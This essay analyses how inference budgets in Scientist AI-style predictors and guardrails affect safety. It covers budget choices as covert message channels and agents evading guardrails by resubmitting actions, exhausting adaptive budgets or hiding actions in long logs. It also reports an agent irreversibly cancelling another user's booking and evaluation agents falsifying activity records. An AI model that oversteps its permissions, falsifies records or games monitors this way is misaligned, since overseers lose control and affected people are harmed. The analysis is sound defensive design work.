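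The main reply to the slack objection is that spare computation does harm only if training rewards its use. Gradient descent strengthens computations that lower the loss, and a plan to influence the world does not lower a predictor's loss if training does not take the consequences of its predictions into account. The spare steps might do nothing, or refine an answer that is already good. Training also usually favours simple solutions, which makes unneeded mechanisms less likely to develop.

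This reply is weaker for a general search procedure that the network learned because hard questions required it. The same weights run on every question, so the search could also run on easy ones, using steps that would otherwise be spare. It would still be a search for better predictions unless the network had also acquired another objective, and having spare steps does not give it one. But this also limits how much scarce computation can contribute to safety. Designers hardly need a tight budget to suppress a hidden objective if nothing in training favours one. If something does, a uniform budget discourages it only on questions hard enough to use the whole budget.

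## What each arrangement leaves to the trained network

Designers of a predictor like the Scientist AI have to combine a network, a sampling method and an inference budget, and each arrangement leaves different choices to trained components. The table compares five such arrangements. In the last two, a trained component also directly influences the amount of computation.

| Arrangement | What trained components decide | From what information | Training signal | What an auditor can check |
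|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fixed: one forward pass | What the layers work on | The question | Prediction loss | The number of layers, but hardly what happens inside them |
| Fixed sample count: a trained Explainer and 1,000 samples per question | Which statements the samples cover | The question | How much the statements improve the prediction | The count and the statements, but not easily what is missing |
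| Variance stop: a trained Explainer, and code that stops when the samples vary little enough | Which statements the samples cover, and so indirectly when the code stops | The question | The same for the Explainer, and none for the stopping rule | Every stop, by rerunning the rule on the recorded samples |
| Difficulty estimator: code divides an operator's total according to a trained model's estimates | How much each question would gain from more samples | Features of the question | Labels from measured results | The estimates, by comparing them with new measurements |
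| Trained reasoning length: reinforcement learning under a cap | How long to reason, and about what | The question and the reasoning so far | Reward for a correct answer, minus a charge for length | The cap and the text, but no correct length exists for comparison |

The fully fixed arrangement is the Scientist AI's "system 1" mode. No component chooses how much computation to use, but attention still selects what the layers work on. An auditor would need probes and patching experiments to find out how it does so.

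With a fixed sample count, the Explainer still determines what the 1,000 samples are about and can affect how much computation each one takes. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the Explainer may arrange its statements in a chain, and the Predictor evaluates each statement given the ones before it. A chain of ten statements takes ten Predictor calls in a row, so 1,000 samples take 10,000 calls for the statements alone, compared with 2,000 for a chain of two. The code has to fix the number of statements as well as the number of samples to fix the amount of computation.

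The system can return the Explainer's statements with its answer so an auditor can read them, but the auditor needs to know the subject to notice what the Explainer left out. Designers could reduce this problem with a rule that automatically adds certain statements, such as "a usable second copy exists" for every question about a deletion.

A variance stop ends sampling once the standard error (the standard deviation of the samples divided by the square root of their number) falls below a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.2 percentage points, the backup question takes about 740 samples. The rule needs no training, but it depends on numbers that trained components produce. If the Explainer's output never includes the possibility of a missing copy, every sample gives 0.1 percent, so the variance is zero and the code stops at the minimum number of samples.

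A difficulty estimator, like the classifier of Zhai and colleagues, learns from measurements that people can repeat. An auditor can run a hundred questions with 100 and with 10,000 samples each and compare the gains with the estimates, but a random selection could miss errors on rare questions. If 1 percent of the training questions concern serious harm, an estimator that misjudges all of them can still be 99 percent accurate. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor's training objective to give safety questions a minimum weight, and designers could apply the same rule to the estimator.

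Bad estimates can also cause a system to exceed the operator's total budget. *Green SARC* (2026) describes a safeguard for AI agents that predicts how many tokens an action will use, rather than how difficult a question is. It uses the errors in earlier predictions to calculate a margin that covers, for example, 95 percent of the overruns. Code then admits an action only if the predicted usage plus the margin fits the budget. A poor estimator widens the margin but doesn't weaken the guarantee. Each admitted action still has up to a 5 percent chance of exceeding the budget, which allows an average of ten overruns in 200 actions. The guarantee also assumes that new actions statistically resemble earlier ones, which an adversary could prevent.

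Training the length of reasoning by reinforcement learning leaves the most to the network. The Sokoban agent learned through such training to gain thinking time by walking in circles. *AdaGuard* (2026) applies a related method to a guardrail that checks text against several policies. The model predicts how difficult each policy is to apply to the text and reasons only about the difficult ones. Engineers first train it on examples, then reward it for reasoning on inputs judged difficult and skipping reasoning on easy ones. *AdaGuard* claims this is as accurate as reasoning about every policy.

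An auditor of such a system can read the reasoning but cannot tell from the text whether the system stopped too soon. The auditor can test for this by forcing longer reasoning on a random sample of cases and counting how often the verdict changes.

### How much information a budget choice can carry

A trained component that chooses among k budgets can pass on at most log₂ k bits per question through its choice, whether to the rest of the system or to someone who observes the choice.

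| Choice for one question | Possible values | Maximum in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 1 | 0 |
| Three reasoning modes | 3 | 1.58 |
| Five sample counts | 5 | 2.32 |
| Sixteen halting steps | 16 | 4 |
| Reasoning length from 1 to 3,000 tokens | 3,000 | 11.55 |
| Whether to reason, separately for 20 policies | 1,048,576 | 20 |

A choice carries the maximum only if all values are equally likely. If a model uses one mode for 90 percent of questions and two others for 5 percent each, each choice carries 0.57 bits on average. Over 1,000 questions, choices among three modes could encode up to 1,585 bits, enough for a message of about 200 characters.

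Other channels can carry much more information than the budget channel. A 50-token statement from the Explainer can carry about 830 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Fixing the sample count reduces the budget channel to zero but does not affect the Explainer's channel. A variance stop also has no explicit budget channel, since no trained component selects a budget. But if sampling can stop anywhere between 100 and 1,000 samples, the stopping point has 901 possible values and can carry up to 9.8 bits. The stopping point depends partly on chance and partly on the network's probabilities.

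The number of bits limits how varied the choices in one channel can be, but it doesn't measure their purpose or the system's agency. A sixteen-sided die produces 4 bits per throw and has no goals. A controller that chooses only between stopping and continuing has a single bit, yet in the backup example that bit can determine whether the deletion goes ahead. Even a network with a fixed budget can plan within a forward pass.

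### A price on computation and the Bayesian target

Learned halting often includes a penalty for each step, which conflicts with one of the formal requirements in the 2026 design. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective J that is zero at the Bayesian posterior and positive for any other predictions, so that the posterior is its unique minimum.

As an example, take a network whose remaining error after n steps is 0.1 × 2⁻ⁿ nats. Nats are the units of the usual logarithmic loss, and the error is the amount by which the network's average loss exceeds that of the posterior. If each step costs 0.005, training minimises:

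0.1 × 2⁻ⁿ + 0.005n

The fourth step removes 0.00625 nats of error, which is more than the penalty for taking it. A fifth would remove only 0.003125 nats, less than the penalty, so the optimum is to halt after step 4. That leaves 0.00625 nats of error, which is enough to affect the guardrail. If a predictor reports a risk of 0.43 percent when the posterior is 1.345 percent, its error is about 0.0062 nats, and the company would allow the deletion.

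A budget fixed at four steps leaves the same error, but training still acts to reduce it. If better training made each step divide the error by four instead of two, the error after four steps would fall to 0.0004 nats. With the step penalty, the network would halt after two steps and the error would still be 0.00625 nats, so the improvement would save computation without making the answers more accurate.

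A per-step penalty can also make two stopping points equally good. At 0.00625 per step, halting after step 3 and halting after step 4 give the same total loss, 0.03125, so training favours neither. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that hidden agentic processes could manipulate outcomes if several answers were equally correct. Their warning concerned questions with contradictory assumptions, for which any probability satisfies the objective. A tie between stopping points similarly leaves the choice to the network, but the choice is much narrower.

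Designers can avoid part of the conflict by training the halting part separately. They train the network to predict well after every step, and train only the halting part to balance accuracy against a penalty for computation. Blocking the gradients from the halting part to the network keeps this penalty from making the network's answers rougher. The network has to learn from its answers at every step, because otherwise the halting part would still determine which steps receive training.

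Bengio and colleagues describe a similar gradient block for another purpose. It keeps losses on predictions about the future from altering the beliefs that explain past data. They have not yet analysed whether that construction meets their formal symmetry requirement.

Blocking gradients makes the posterior the network's target again, but not the whole system's. In the 2026 paper, "Predictor" normally covers the full prediction, including any averaging over the Explainer's statements. By the same logic, the Predictor would include a halting part that determines which answer the system returns, and that system still halts after step 4.

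It would be cleaner to train the extra component only to estimate how much further computation would reduce the error, and to set the penalty on computation in code. The answer would still fall short of the posterior, as it does with a fixed budget. But training would not reward the shortfall, and an operator could lower the penalty for important questions.

### What a fixed budget leaves open

A fixed budget per call does not limit the number of calls. In the backup example, a thousand samples produce the right verdict about 98 percent of the time. If an agent submits the same deletion 35 times and each attempt draws new samples, the chance that at least one is approved is slightly better than even. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so the scaffold has to recognise repeated proposals and either reject them or pool their samples.

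Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that repeated calls would also turn the system into an agent if its outputs and new observations were fed into its next query. Each call could have the same fixed budget, while this loop could continue for as long as the surrounding code allowed.

Hand-written stopping rules leave a different gap because they depend on the network's uncertainty. For example, the code might stop after 100 samples if they all agree. If the Predictor correctly gives the second copy a probability of 95 percent, all 100 samples include the copy only 0.6 percent of the time. If it overconfidently gives 99.5 percent, they all include it 61 percent of the time. An auditor who reran the rule on the recorded samples would find that it had worked as written, even if the Predictor was overconfident.

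Developers can also tune a budget based on its results. Suppose customers complain about blocked deletions and the company reduces the sample count from 1,000 to 200. On the backup question, the chance of a wrong approval rises from about 2 percent to about 21 percent. The network's weights have not changed, but the company has selected a less accurate version of the system because of its effects on the world.

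It is unclear whether consequence-invariant training covers a sample count that an operator changes later. But the requirement of explicit, audited criteria applies to every selection in the scaffold, and Bengio and colleagues list acceptable examples:

- the training objective
- calibration on the training dataset
- fixed evaluation suites
- how well a prediction still holds once its own release is taken into account
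- safety measures that use the Predictor's own estimates of harm

Customer complaints are not on this list, although the list is not exhaustive. A company would comply if it chose its sample count by accuracy on a fixed set of test questions. It would also comply if it used a variance stop or a limit on resubmissions, provided it wrote down the rule and had it audited. A trained difficulty estimator is harder to classify. Code can apply an explicit threshold to its output, but the reasons for a particular estimate remain in the trained weights. Testing the estimator on fixed data would meet one of the listed criteria without making those reasons explicit.

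Little feedback enters through tuning. A developer who chooses among 16 budgets every month passes on at most 48 bits a year. But each choice affects every question, and a company that always keeps the budget that draws the fewest complaints will tend to select for underestimates of risk.

### Equal budgets in a guardrail

Equal budgets concentrate errors on the hardest questions. Suppose a guardrail screens 100 actions a day with 1,000 samples each. Ninety are easy because every sample gives a risk of 0.1 percent, so the verdict is always right. For the other ten, each sample has a 2 percent chance of including a rare combination of faults that raises the risk to 60 percent, and otherwise gives 0.1 percent. The average risk is about 1.3 percent, so company policy requires the guardrail to block all ten. With 1,000 samples, it wrongly allows each of them about 15 percent of the time, so it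 lets through an average of 1.5 dangerous actions a day.

The safety theorem in the 2026 paper concerns Predictors that underestimate harm in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes like these, which result from too little data or computation. They illustrate the difference with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To permit a large-scale harm, the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1 percent, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the 1 percent illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

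Sampling errors are roughly independent across questions if each question draws new samples, but errors caused by too few layers are correlated. For example, a network that cannot follow logs of more than 300 entries may fail on most such logs, and an agent that discovered this could hide dangerous actions in long logs.

### Wider margins and abstention

The company can compensate for a small budget with a wider margin. Blocking at an estimated risk of 0.8 percent instead of 1 percent reduces wrong approvals of the ten dangerous actions from 15 percent to about 2 percent. But it also blocks more actions that the policy allows. If the same faults appear in only 1 percent of the samples, the risk is 0.7 percent, and the guardrail now blocks the action about 30 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

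Fewer harmless actions would be blocked if the margin were wide only for uncertain estimates, as Bengio and colleagues recommend. They mention an explicit error estimator as future work, which, like a difficulty estimator, would have to recognise hard questions. A designer who rejects a trained estimator for the inference budget may therefore still need one to set the margin.

Abstention means withholding the prediction, which for a guardrail usually means blocking the action. In the 2026 design, the guardrail compares the probability of a harmful event H under both options and withholds the prediction if:

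logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) ≥ α

Here logit p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, and α is a threshold that people choose. In the backup example, the probability of harm is 1.345 percent if the deletion goes ahead. If blocking it on an ordinary server carries a 0.1 percent risk of harm, the two logits differ by 2.6. If the server is nearly full and blocking the deletion carries a 1 percent risk of a damaging crash, they differ by 0.3. With α set to 1, the guardrail blocks the deletion on the ordinary server and allows it on the full one.

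Abstention is a good remedy only where doing nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues assume in their definition that it is safe, and note that other cases need a separate analysis of the threshold. Emergencies are probably among those cases, and they may also raise questions that a small inference budget handles badly.

The guardrail can also refer uncertain cases to people, who could probably review ten hard actions a day but not thousands. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, place the Predictor in a deployment layer where explicit criteria determine whether an action proceeds, needs further verification or human approval, or is replaced by a safer fallback. For example, if an agent proposes a software patch, the Predictor would estimate whether the patch will repair the vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness.

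### More computation for dangerous cases

More computation on the hard questions can prevent wrong approvals without blocking more harmless actions. The guardrail in the example uses 100,000 samples a day. If the actions arrive together, code could stop sampling an action after 300 samples if they all agree, and divide the remaining budget equally among the other actions. The ninety easy actions then use 27,000 samples, which leaves 7,300 for each of the ten dangerous ones. Wrong approvals fall from 15 percent to about 0.3 percent without increasing the total number of samples.

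Most of this improvement depends on the minimum. If the code can stop after 100 samples, then in 13 percent of cases the rare faults don't appear and the guardrail approves the action. The adaptive budget is then hardly better than the equal one. A programmer who doesn't know how rare the relevant faults are can't be sure that 300 is enough either.

*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) analyses a related design in which a model asks the user a clarifying question whenever it estimates that the risk is high, up to a maximum number of questions. In the paper's bound, risk remains when the estimate misses a critical step, the clarification fails to resolve the risk, or the budget has run out. Extra sampling can fail in the same ways. In the example, missed faults account for about 0.2 percentage points of the remaining error, and sampling error after 7,300 samples accounts for about 0.1. The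 budget could run out if many more hard actions arrived. An agent could cause this deliberately by submitting harmless actions that look hard, whereas a fixed count reserves the same computation for every action.

*RADE* (2026) proposes that routers that allocate computation should consider the possible consequences of a request as well as its difficulty. It argues that such a router is both a safety policy and a way to save money, because it determines how much competence, evidence and oversight a request receives.

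Lu and Bengio describe a case in which this distinction could have mattered. According to ABC News, an Australian user asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It removed the person at the front of the queue and could not restore the reservation. Cancelling a booking looks routine, so a router based only on difficulty might have given it very little computation. One that also accounted for consequences could have checked whether the action was reversible and whom it affected.

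Designers can write code that takes consequences into account without training the network to seek them. The requirement for the scaffold allows the code to use the Predictor's estimates of harm as a criterion, so it may draw 10,000 samples if an error would destroy customer data and 300 if it would destroy a test file. Under consequence-invariant training, designers could not reward a trained allocator for the incidents it prevented.

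Any rule for allocating computation can fail if an agent can falsify the information the rule uses. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Lu and Bengio report that about 7 percent of the agents investigators examined had tested a way to make an activity record show one command when they had run another. If the guardrail relied on such a record, a dangerous action could pass as an easy one and receive only the minimum number of samples. The code should therefore take its information from sources the agent cannot alter, and set the minimum high enough to detect serious faults even when an action looks harmless.
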